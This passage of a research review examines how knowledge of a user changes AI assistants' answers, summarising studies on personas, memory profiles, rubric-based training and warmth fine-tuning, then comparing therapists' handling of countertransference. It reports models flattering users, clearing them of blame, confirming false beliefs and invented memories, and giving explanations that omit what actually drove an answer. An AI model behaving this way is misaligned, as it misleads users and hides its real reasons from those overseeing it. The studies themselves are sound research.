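Because spelling and education are different things, Zhou and colleagues' experiment can't show whether a model gives less information to someone who seems uneducated. The paired-question test for dialect would work here too, if the researcher varied only what the model is told about the person's education. *MIRA* (2026), a bilingual audit of answers to low-risk medical questions, checks whether different users get comparable information for making their own judgement, which is a suitable standard here. By that standard, all three people with a positive test need the figure of 9%,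 the reason it is so low and the advice to have a follow-up test.

### Whether the explanation is the real reason

An explanation can justify an answer by giving reasons the reader can check, or it can describe how the model reached the answer. Both explanations of the 9% are sound justifications. They can't both describe how the model reached that figure unless it calculated it both ways, and it may have used neither. This usually matters little, because someone with a positive test mainly wants to know whether 9% is right, and can check it by following the count.

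Tailoring an explanation matters more when something other than the stated reasons produced the answer. Suppose the assistant tells the analyst that B is the clear winner because 27.5% is nearly double 15%. The arithmetic is correct, but if the assistant would have told anyone else to wait, it called B the winner because she was certain, and the explanation leaves that out. Tailoring makes the omission harder to notice because she gets the kind of reason she finds convincing.

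A developer can test for this without looking inside the model. If adding the friend's story to a question about the positive test changes the answer, but the explanation never mentions the friend, the explanation has left out a cause. If the answer stays the same, the story probably didn't affect it, though the explanation still may not describe how the model reached the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. This can reveal more, but the model generates that text too, and it can leave out the same influences.

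Some systems deliberately hide part of the reason for adapting a reply. ExPerT instructed the model never to mention the user's expertise, so that participants couldn't tell which reply was adapted. That is good practice in an experiment, but in a product, a user mistaken for a novice wouldn't know why the answer was so basic and would have no reason to correct the model's assumption.

COMPASS has an easier task because it explains a plan that a separate program has produced, and the plan's costs and chances of success are on record. Anyone can check the financial and technical versions of the explanation against that record. An assistant that answers from its own model has no such record, so it should treat "why is that true?" and "how did you get that?" as different questions. It can tailor its answer to the first as much as the user likes, but it may have to answer the second by saying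 that it doesn't know.

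## When knowledge of the user changes the model's judgement

An assistant that knows a user is anxious can break bad news to her gently. It can also decide that the news isn't so bad, and someone who reads only one reply may not be able to tell which it has done. Affective alignment means adapting warmth, validation and tone to the user. In principle, an assistant could do plenty of this and still keep its epistemic independence, meaning that its conclusions depend only on the evidence.

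To find out whether models keep their tone separate from their judgement, researchers send the same request with and without information about the user, then compare the tone and the verdict separately. Studies from 2026 consistently found that the tone usually softens, but their findings on the verdict differ, mostly because the researchers gave the models different kinds of information and measured different things.

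### Invented users

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They randomly drew attributes such as age, income and personality traits, and had GPT-4o turn each set into a short self-description. Each model answered every question with and without one of these personas, and was not told how to use it. GPT-4o mini then compared the two replies and picked, for example, the more emotionally validating one. If the persona made no difference, the personalised reply would win half the time.

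The questions came from Reddit. Half were open-ended requests for advice. The others were moral dilemmas from a forum called "Am I the Asshole", where readers had decided that the person asking was at fault.

| How often the personalised reply was... | Advice | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| more validating | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| more tentative ("you might" instead of "you should") | 70.0% | 68.3% |
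| more accepting of how the user framed the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| harder on the user | not measured | 50.3% |

Validation increased significantly in six of the nine models for advice and in seven for moral dilemmas. In the dilemmas, the models' responses became gentler but assigned the user just as much blame, which is how personalisation should work.

On advice questions, personalised replies were much more likely to challenge the user's framing, which Kelley and Riedl count as greater independence. One question was how to avoid regretting big purchases. A model that knows nothing about the user will probably offer tips, but one told that the user is impulsive and prone to worry may suggest that the spending itself is the problem. That could be valuable, but the traits were random, so nobody could check whether such a diagnosis was right. A one-line question from a stranger also contains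 little to challenge. The result shows that models reframe more when given a user's personality, but not necessarily that their judgement improves.

### Holding a position in a debate

Kelley and Riedl also had models defend positions such as "Entrepreneurship is inherently beneficial to society" to a user who replied "I strongly disagree with your argument". The models then answered with and without a persona for the user, and the personalised answer was more open 72.6% of the time. When the user strongly agreed instead, the personalised answer was more open 68.1% of the time.

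In one model, Qwen3 235B, a sentence or two giving the user's age, gender, education, job status and income level was enough to make the reply to a disagreement more open in 83.5% of cases. A passage of typical persona length about Washington, DC, had no effect. Across the nine models, personas that seemed to want validation got more open replies than those that seemed to prefer directness.

Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation weakens a model's independence when it acts as a peer rather than an adviser. This first experiment supports that only weakly, because the judging model measured openness by looking for hedges, questions and acknowledgements, and a debater can say "you may have a point" without changing sides. In the advice test, the researchers had treated hedging as a matter of tone.

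A second experiment did count how often a model changed sides. Two copies of Qwen3 235B argued for ten rounds, one defending a position and the other challenging it, and the defender abandoned its position more often as the rounds went on. Giving the defender the challenger's persona didn't make this more likely. It did so significantly more often only when the challenger argued from personal experience, describing its family, its feelings and what it had at stake. The same thing happened when a simulated user had a long-term goal, such as keeping to a budget, and pressed for something that would undermine that goal.

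These personal rebuttals also contained different arguments from the impersonal ones, and the defender's instructions allowed it to reconsider if an argument was compelling. The result about goals is more worrying, because first-hand experience is sometimes a good reason to change one's mind about a policy but a much worse reason to tell someone that she can overspend and still keep to her budget. Both results come from a single model playing both sides of the argument.

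### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten dilemmas adapted from posts on the same Reddit forum. Readers had judged each of the original posters to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question like "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" A reply counted as agreement only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

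The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversation, or with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a model had extracted from that conversation.

| Model | Agreement with no history | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
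| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared the user in roughly 75% of cases, up from 30% without one. The rate for GPT 4.1 Mini rose less, but it started at 73% and so could rise by at most 27 points.

The profiles contained only information that was already in the conversations, yet in three models they had a much larger effect. This may be partly because they came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information itself. If so, the 45 points measure what happens when a developer tells Gemini to tailor its answer, and a profile without that instruction might have less effect.

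Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers filled the history with unrelated conversations written by ChatGPT, agreement rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because many of the long histories made it produce gibberish and the researchers left those cases out.

A separate test of political mirroring used Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. Each model explained one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, and students rated how close the explanation came to their own views. Access to a student's conversation made no significant difference by itself. But the students also rated how well the model had guessed their politics, and the better the guess, the closer the explanations came to their views. Explanations from a model with a very accurate guess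 scored about a quarter to half a point higher for closeness, on a four-point scale, than those from a model that couldn't guess.

A model that picks an immigration policy the user already likes may say nothing false, because many policies are reasonable, but the user hears less about the alternatives. This is a subtler problem than telling someone they did nothing wrong.

### Profiles that fit the question

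In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study from October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues counted only unwarranted agreement as a fault. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement from one particular synthetic person, and labelled in advance how well founded each claim was. A grading model then decided whether a reply had failed to challenge a claim that needed it. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

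The researchers sent these messages to 14 models and varied the text that came before them.

| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 points |
| The user's profile, then a long run of science, maths and coding questions | +2.42 points |
| A long conversation that reveals a person, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
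| Somebody else's profile | little change |
| A long run of science, maths and coding questions | −1.45 points |

The profile had its largest effect when it came directly before the message. Every model became more agreeable, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The spread suggests that giving a model a profile doesn't inevitably cause the problem. Even the newest models in the study already have successors, which may do better or worse.

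The profile had about the same effect on high-stakes claims, where it added 6.99 points, as on medium-stakes ones, where it added 6.94. The user's attitude made a larger difference. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those from users who seemed to welcome it.

### Why the advice results differ

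Kelley and Riedl found that personal information did not change moral judgements, while Jain and colleagues found that it often removed the blame altogether. Both took their dilemmas from the same forum.

The difference in how the two studies measured blame can't explain the gap. Kelley and Riedl asked which of two replies blamed the user more, while Jain and colleagues asked whether a reply blamed the user at all. Suppose a persona had removed all blame from 45% of replies and made no difference to the rest. The personalised reply would have been harsher in about half of the other 55% of pairs, or roughly 28% of all pairs. Kelley and Riedl found 50.3%, so an effect as large as Gemini's would have been obvious in their data.

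The two studies also worded their questions differently and allowed answers of different lengths. Kelley and Riedl rewrote each dilemma neutrally, asked whether "the user" was justified, and allowed about 250 words for the answer. Jain and colleagues had the user ask "Was I wrong?" and allowed 75 words, which leaves little room for both comfort and criticism. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists grammatical person, model, language and topic among the features that affect sycophancy. The two studies had no models in common.

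The most likely explanation is the personal information and what the models were told to do with it. Kelley and Riedl's traits were random and came without instructions, so they resembled the "somebody else's profile" condition in the Meta study, which barely changed agreement. Jain and colleagues used profiles of real people, but they had rewritten the dilemmas to suit any student, so a profile had no special connection to the question. The instruction to personalise is therefore a more likely cause than the realism of the profiles. An experiment could settle this by giving the same models the same dilemmas with random, real and absent profiles, each with and without the instruction, which none of the three studies did.

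The finding that personalisation strengthens independence in open-ended advice is compatible with the Meta study, because the two studies looked at different behaviours. The same reply can tell a user that she is asking the wrong question and confirm one of her false beliefs.

### Memory and facts

Models often agree with a user's mistake even without a profile of the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that when users stated a wrong opinion, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. The rate was nearly the same whether users called themselves beginners or experts. Kelley and Riedl found that models' accuracy on law and philosophy exam questions fell by about 14 percentage points when the user strongly believed a wrong answer, and that adding a persona made almost no further difference.

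Memory systems seem to do more damage. They store details from past conversations and retrieve the ones that look relevant to a new message. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with and without them, using 1,700 questions built around 20 users. Some questions contained factual errors related to the user's profile, and models that resisted these errors better scored higher. GPT-4o mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with the four memory systems. Qwen3-32B fell from 92 to between 52 and 60. With memory, the models were also more likely to side with the user in moral and social disputes.

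They even became more likely to confirm things the user had never told them. GPT-4o mini's score for rejecting such false memories fell from 68 to between 22 and 27. This is particularly awkward for an assistant with a memory, because users will reasonably assume it is checking its records.

The exam results and the memory results appear to conflict because they involve different kinds of error. The wrong exam answers were unrelated to the personas, whereas Hu and colleagues built their errors around what the assistant knew about the user. The Meta study also found that a profile did most harm when it fitted the message. Both studies used synthetic users to try to provoke the models into agreeing, so their figures measure how vulnerable the models are, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

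Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to retrieval. The memory systems returned stored details even when none were relevant, and the models gave those details more than twice as much weight per token as the user's question. They tried five remedies, such as having the model judge whether each memory was relevant before it replied. The most effective remedies improved scores by up to 20%, but often made the assistant worse at recalling things it should remember. Those that preserved recall improved scores by no more than 6.7%.

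Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction. That would suit the analyst with the checkout test, since her seniority doesn't affect what can be concluded from 80 visitors. It is harder to do when a good answer must both correct the user and take their circumstances into account, as with many medical questions.

### How training can reward agreement

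Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three large collections of human preferences to see whether raters reward agreement. In HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people from five countries to capture a range of values.

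Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was often right. But in Chatbot Arena, voters also favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships, by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, people slightly favoured disagreement with such claims. The effect of human feedback therefore depends on who gives it and what they are asked to judge. Even if the ratings are fair, a model trained mostly on valid claims might learn that agreement is rewarded whether or not a claim is valid. The researchers didn't train a model on these datasets, so they can't say how much of this a model would learn.

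Developers increasingly have another model judge replies against a written rubric instead of relying on human taste. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

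They then used these rubrics for reinforcement learning on a small Llama model. The method they chose compares each reply's score with those of the model's other replies to the same request:

Advantage = (reply's score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The division means a small but consistent preference can have a large effect. Suppose the judge scores four replies to the analyst 7, 7, 7 and 8, with the extra point for agreeing that B is the clear winner. The agreeable reply has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the scores had been 4, 4, 4 and 8.

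After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on its opposite and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral rubric. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points, but it appeared for all 20 values and was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect. When they picked values at random, the effect went in both directions. A developer can address this fairly easily by reading a rubric before training on it and removing any line that rewards giving way.

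### Training a model to be warm

Warmth and deference are separate in principle, but training a model to be warmer can also make it more deferential. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies with more empathy, informality and validating language, and told it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on questions with known answers, including questions about medicine and common falsehoods.

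The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions, with error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. In one illustration, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and then replies, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

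Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the errors weren't simply due to a loss of capability. Fine-tuning alone didn't explain them either. When three of the models were given the same training with replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, caused a similar but smaller and less consistent loss of accuracy.

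It's less clear which part of the warmth did the harm. It included validating language, and a model trained to say "that makes complete sense" may start treating the user's claims as if they made sense. Informality might be harmless by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues think that human writing may also contribute, because people often soften the truth when they are being kind. They suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they haven't tested this.

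### What agreement does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) examines how sycophantic advice affects the people who receive it. It first compares 11 models with human advisers and finds that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In dilemmas where Reddit readers had found the user at fault, the models still took the user's side 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one in which somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

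In three experiments, 2,405 people received replies that either endorsed or criticised what they had done in a conflict or dilemma. Participants in two of the experiments imagined being in the dilemma and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After one conversation, those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where participants whose actions were endorsed rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends.

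The participants also rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "honest". A developer who relies on satisfaction ratings would therefore choose the version that left users less willing to repair their relationships. However, the study measured stated intentions and didn't follow people to see whether they apologised.

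In one of the experiments, the researchers varied the tone as well as the verdict. Warm, human-sounding replies and flat, machine-like ones had the same effect on how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends. The effect depended on whether the reply took their side. This fits the idea that an assistant can be kind without doing harm, as long as it doesn't change its judgement to suit the user. It also means developers can't fix the problem by making a sycophantic assistant sound less friendly. Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't help either.

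The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from disapproval making them more humble. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" and gets a balanced discussion may conclude that the answer is no. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a study that includes a model's ordinary behaviour as a baseline, both in discussions of contested opinions and in feedback on people's own writing.

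Gentle wording can mislead in a similar way. Kelley and Riedl point out that users may mistake consistent empathy and hedging for agreement, even when a careful reading would show that the model disagreed. An assistant that softens its tone for an anxious user may therefore need to state its conclusion more plainly.

### Does style alone change the answer?

All of this research gave the models more than a style to match, such as a persona, a history, a mistaken belief or training in warmth, so it doesn't show whether a model that matched a user's style without knowing anything about their views would reach different conclusions. No direct test has turned up, although several studies come close.

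*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) comes closest to testing whether matching a user's style changes a model's conclusions. It placed real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots before questions that had nothing to do with who was asking, and found that the answers varied with the writer's identity. But real conversations reveal people's interests and opinions as well as their style, and the study didn't measure whether the models had matched the users' style. *It's How You Ask* (2026) isolates style better. It found that requests with features associated with women's speech, such as hedges and tag questions, got simpler and less formal replies, and that the models weren't merely mirroring the complexity of the request. The differences it found were in the style of the replies, though, not in their conclusions.

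Formality may matter less. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) put 70 questions to a research assistant in versions that ranged from very formal to very informal, and found no strong evidence that formality affected answer quality. Each level of formality had only 9 to 15 usable questions, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

The form of a reply can affect its content. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) examined 144 cases in which a model had a habitual answer in ordinary chat. When the model was asked for JSON, a format meant for computers, the answers shifted significantly in 76 cases (53%), against about 10% expected by chance. Changing the format isn't the same as matching a user, and a model's habitual answers are probably easier to shift than its answer to a sum. But the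 result makes it unsafe to assume that a model's answer is fixed before its wording.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write the same request, containing the same mistaken claim, in a casual and a formal style, and ask for a casual and a formal reply to each. If A(user's style, reply's style) is how often the model accepts the mistake, then

Matching effect = [A(casual, casual) + A(formal, formal)] / 2 − [A(casual, formal) + A(formal, casual)] / 2

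Suppose the model accepts the mistake in 32% of casual replies to casual users and 26% of formal replies to formal users, but in 24% and 26% of replies in the two mismatched pairings. The average is 29% for matched replies and 25% for mismatched ones, so the matching effect is 4 percentage points. Both averages give equal weight to each reply style and each type of user, so the difference can't come from casual replies being more careless or casual users getting worse answers overall. The researchers could then repeat the test without the mistaken claim to see whether matching also affects accuracy and confidence when users have expressed no view.

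## How therapists stay close to a client and keep their own view

A psychotherapist has to understand how the world looks to a client without coming to see it the same way. A client who feels misunderstood may leave, but a therapist who agrees with everything he says can't help him notice where he is wrong. Therapists have argued about this balance for more than a century. Their experience matters for AI assistants too, since Ibrahim and colleagues proposed using skilled therapists' replies as training examples of warm disagreement.

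### From interference to information

Countertransference means a therapist's emotional reactions to a client, especially those that arise from the therapist's own unresolved conflicts. Sigmund Freud introduced the term in 1910 for an analyst's unconscious, defensive response to transference, the feelings and expectations that a patient carries over from earlier relationships. He thought it always did harm. According to *Therapist Perspectives on Countertransference* (Hayes, McCracken and colleagues, 1998), he was "almost inclined to insist" that analysts recognise it in themselves and overcome it.

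*Clinician Diagnostic Ratings and Countertransference Reactions Towards Grandiose and Vulnerable Narcissism* (Day, Biberdzic and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what Freud had in mind. After a cancelled session, a patient accuses his clinician of not really caring. The accusation hurts her more than it should because her own past has left her needing people to see her as compassionate.

Around 1950, Paula Heimann, Margaret Little and other analysts widened the term "countertransference" to cover all of a therapist's reactions, and argued that these could reveal something about the client. *Clinicians' Emotional Reactions toward Patients with Depressive Symptoms in Mood Disorders*, a 2022 review, describes this change as a move from a one-person to a two-person view of therapy. Freud had wanted the analyst to be a blank screen, but his successors assumed that both people shape what happens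 between them. Day and colleagues describe a clinician who feels confused and disoriented with a chaotic patient, and who understands the patient's situation better once she notices her own reaction. She might instead become stern and controlling, and later learn that his parents had treated him in much the same way.

On the wider view, the therapist has to work out how much of a feeling comes from her and how much from the client. *Navigating the Countertransference Experience* (Barreto and Matos, 2024) describes what can go wrong in each case.

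| Main source of the reaction | If the therapist ignores it | If she gives it too much weight |
|---|---|---|
| Her own conflicts | She acts on it and burdens the client | She becomes absorbed in herself |
| The client's way of relating to people | She misses what it could tell her about him | She blames him for her own problems |

They also show how a therapist can end up confirming a client's worst expectations. A man whom others have repeatedly abandoned keeps asking whether therapy is worth continuing. His therapist feels unappreciated and powerless, gradually loses interest, and so gives up on him as the others did.

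### Five abilities

Suppose a client has stopped speaking to his sister after a quarrel. He tells his therapist, "You're the only person who understands me. You'd have done the same, wouldn't you?" The therapist feels flattered and wants to say yes.

Hayes and colleagues list five abilities that earlier research had linked to managing such reactions. With self-insight, the therapist notices that she is flattered and knows why praise works on her. Conceptual understanding means using theory to interpret the situation, for instance by asking whether the client recruits an ally whenever he falls out with someone. Empathy keeps her attention on how hurt he is. Self-integration, a stable sense of who she is and which feelings are hers, keeps her from depending on his admiration. Anxiety management lets her tolerate the prospect of disappointing him. She might then say, "It sounds as if she really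 hurt you. I wasn't there, though, and I wonder how it looked to her."

Experience doesn't make these reactions go away. Hayes and colleagues analysed interviews that eight psychologists gave after 127 therapy sessions. Peers considered all eight to be experts. The psychologists described reactions that they traced to unresolved conflicts. Some reactions drew them towards the client, others led them to avoid something, and some affected how they planned the treatment.

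Self-insight alone may not be enough. In laboratory studies that Hayes and colleagues review, therapists showed less countertransference behaviour when they were both aware of their feelings and kept to a theoretical framework. Dadlani (2010), in *Countertransference Behavior and Alliance Quality*, compared eight trainees and found that those with more self-insight showed more countertransference behaviour, although their clients rated the relationship more highly. Eight trainees are too few to establish much, but it is plausible that a person can anticipate a reaction and still act on it.

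### Neither colluding nor retaliating

A therapist colludes when she joins the client in the view or habit that causes him trouble, and retaliates when she hits back at a client who has provoked her. Day and colleagues advise clinicians who treat narcissistic patients to resist both urges. Clinicians may retaliate by criticising, blaming or dismissing the patient, or collude by empathising and encouraging too much and denying that he contributes to his own difficulties.

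Their survey suggests that sympathy can affect a clinician's judgement as well as her manner. They asked 180 clinicians for their impressions of two invented patients, whose descriptions were meant to show equally severe narcissism. The grandiose patient made the clinicians angry, while the vulnerable one made them sad and sympathetic. Of the clinicians who offered a diagnosis, 98% recognised narcissistic personality disorder in the grandiose patient but only 24% in the vulnerable one, whom they also rated as less impaired. The two descriptions listed different symptoms, so sympathy may explain only part of the gap. Still, the clinicians' response to the vulnerable patient resembles that of the models that cleared users of blame once they had a profile of them.

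Physicians face the same two temptations. *Improving the physician-patient relationship utilizing psychodynamic psychology* warns that a doctor with strong negative feelings may attack a patient, while one with strong positive feelings may falsely reassure him, for example by saying it doesn't matter that he hasn't taken his medication.

A therapist can also mistake a pleasant relationship for a useful one. Flaaten, Langfeldt and Morken (2024), in *Antisocial personality disorder and therapeutic pessimism*, describe the "illusory treatment alliance", in which a therapist believes she and the patient are working together because she wishes it were true. The patient may be faking self-understanding to get her support for early parole. Clinicians are therefore encouraged to check with people around the patient. Flaaten and colleagues also cite research in which good relationships with such patients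 depended on being attentive and non-judgemental while holding firm boundaries.

Supervision helps therapists manage all this. A therapist regularly discusses her cases with another clinician, who hasn't spent months with the client and can more easily see when she has begun to take his side or dread his visits. Some therapists do this with colleagues of equal rank, and therapists interviewed for *Therapists' perceptions of alliance barriers in the parent–therapist relationship* (2025) mentioned both supervision and peer discussion. Hayes and colleagues also mention listening to recordings of sessions, having therapy oneself, and meeting one's own needs outside work so as not to seek approval from clients.

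*Referral of patients with emotionally unstable personality disorder for specialist psychological therapy* (2021) lists supervision as a common feature of successful treatments for the disorder. It warns that clinicians' unexamined reactions to patients can turn into cruelty or abandonment. Whenever clinicians suddenly decide to discharge a patient or refer them elsewhere, it advises them to ask whether they have a good clinical reason or simply want to be rid of the patient.

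### Does managing reactions help clients?

Three meta-analyses published together in 2018 pooled the research on countertransference and its management.

| What the studies compared | Correlation | 95% interval | Studies | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countertransference reactions and therapy outcome | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.03 | 14 | 973 |
| Management and countertransference reactions | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.10 | 13 | 1,065 |
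| Management and therapy outcome | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.60 | 9 | 392 |

Clients of therapists with stronger reactions did slightly worse, and clients of therapists who managed their reactions better did noticeably better. The squared correlation, or the share of variation two measures have in common, was about 3% for reactions and outcome and 15% for management and outcome. In all three analyses, results varied between studies more than chance would explain, so the averages may not apply to any particular kind of therapy.

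If management helped clients only by reducing a therapist's reactions, its correlation with outcome should be about 0.27 × 0.16, or 0.04, but it is 0.39. Management may help in other ways, such as by letting a therapist learn from a reaction she still has. People who rate a therapist as good at managing her feelings may also be partly rating how good she is at therapy in general.

These are correlations, and a client's progress can also affect the therapist, since it is easier to stay calm with someone who is getting better. Øvstebø, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Countertransference, alliance, and outcome in the treatment of patients with personality disorder*, followed 365 patients, 31% of whom didn't complete treatment as planned. Therapists' feelings of inadequacy rose faster in those treatments, by about 0.03 points a month on a scale from 0 to 4. Those feelings may have driven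 patients away, or they may have arisen because the therapists realised that the treatment was failing.

### Talking alike in therapy

If staying close to a client matters, therapists who do it well might also talk more like their clients. Shapira, Atzil-Slonim and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Linguistic Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, looked for this in 872 Hebrew transcripts from 68 clients and 59 therapists, who formed 74 pairs. The word-counting program behind most language style matching (LSM) scores doesn't support Hebrew, so they compared how often the two speakers used each part of speech, along with punctuation that marked pauses and questions. They then calculated a distance for each session:

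Distance = √[½ D(c, m) + ½ D(t, m)]

Here c and t are the client's and therapist's proportions, m is the average of the two, and D(p, m) is the sum of p × log(p / m) over all the categories. Identical proportions give a distance of 0, so a *lower* distance means the two people talked more alike.

The average distance between a client's words and their therapist's words in the same session was 0.174. It rose only to 0.179 with the same therapist's words from a different session, but to 0.218 with another therapist's words. Most of the similarity therefore came from the pair, and very little from the particular session.

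Shapira and colleagues then related distance to two questionnaires. After each session, the client and the therapist rated their alliance, or how well they were working together. Before each session, the client rated how well he was functioning in life on a scale from 0 to 40. The results depended on what the researchers compared.

| Comparison | Alliance | Client's functioning at the next session |
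|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which a pair talked more alike than it usually did | Better | Better |
| Pairs that talked more alike on average than other pairs | No clear link | Worse |

When a pair's distance was 0.05 below its own average, the client tended to score about 0.9 points higher at the start of the next session. But when one pair's average distance was 0.05 below another's, the client in the first pair tended to score about 2.4 points lower. Both differences are modest, since a client's score has to change by 5 points to count as a reliable change.

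Both results can be true. People make more mistakes when they type faster than they usually do, yet fast typists often make fewer mistakes than slow ones. Similarly, a session in which a therapist and client talk more alike than usual may be a good one for them, even if many of the most distressed clients are in pairs that always talk alike. Perhaps therapists adapt more to clients who are struggling.

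The paper calls functioning "treatment outcome", but this analysis uses clients' average level of functioning, not how much they improved. A client who started very badly and improved a great deal could still have a low average. The finding therefore doesn't show that talking alike made therapy less effective.

The result for individual sessions could also be misleading, because pairs talked more alike as treatment went on and the model didn't account for how far along treatment was. If clients also felt better over time, the two trends would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. However, clients' functioning before a session had no clear link with how alike the pair talked during it, which makes it less likely that clients simply talked more like their therapists after a good week.

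Therapists and clients can grow more similar without imitating each other. When clients reliably improved, they and their therapists converged most in their use of questions. Clients said "what" more often over time, while therapists said it less. The clients may have started to ask themselves the questions their therapists used to ask.

A longer-term study, *Implicit relational aspects of the therapeutic relationship in psychoanalytic treatments* (Aafjes-Van Doorn, Spina and colleagues, 2024), measured how closely each speaker's function words followed the other's, turn by turn, in 540 sessions from 27 treatments. Matching was unrelated to outcome, although 27 treatments are too few to rule out a small effect. It fell during sessions and showed no consistent trend from one session to the next.

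Therapists in that study matched their patients less than their patients matched them, whereas ChatGPT did more of the matching in Blevins's data. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, and psychoanalysts often say very little, which may lower their scores. But a good listener evidently doesn't need to do most of the adapting.

### Who follows whom

Most research on synchrony in therapy concerns movement, voice and bodily signals such as sweating. Lucherini Angeletti, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The Self and Its Intersubjective Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, review this work and find that it can matter who leads. In a study by Altmann and colleagues of 267 patients with social anxiety, those who tended to follow their therapist's movements early in treatment had fewer interpersonal problems at the end. Patients whose therapists tended to follow them ended with more depressive symptoms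 and interpersonal problems.

A therapist who follows a client's movements is the closest parallel to an assistant that copies its user, so this looks like a warning. However, therapists may follow more when a patient is very unwell. Having the therapist lead doesn't always help either. Reich and colleagues studied vocal pitch in 52 patients, and those whose pitch followed the therapist's more closely rated the alliance as poorer.

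More synchrony isn't reliably better either. Paulick and colleagues grouped 143 patients by how their therapy ended. Movement synchrony was lowest among patients who dropped out without improving and highest among those who didn't improve but agreed with their therapist to stop. Patients who improved were in the middle. Some pairs may have got on so comfortably that nothing changed, but the review reports other studies in which more synchrony went with better results. None of this research measured wording, so it can't show how closely an assistant should match a user's style.

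### Fitting in, departing and fitting again

In 1993 the psychologist Terence Tracey proposed that the right amount of accommodation changes over the course of therapy. His model concerns complementarity, which is how well one person's behaviour fits what the other's invites. In *Client-Therapist Complementarity and Therapeutic Outcome*, Dietzel (1971) explains the idea with two scales. On the dominance scale, opposites fit, so someone who asks for guidance invites the other person to take charge. On the friendliness scale, like fits like, so warmth invites warmth and hostility invites hostility.

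Suppose a client apologises constantly and wants her therapist to tell her what to do. Early on, the therapist meets her expectations by offering some guidance, which makes her feel safe enough to stay. In the middle stage, he stops meeting them. When she asks whether to take a job, he asks what she thinks, because more advice would confirm her belief that she can't decide for herself. By the end she is more confident and expects something different from him, so he can meet her expectations again without restoring the old pattern.

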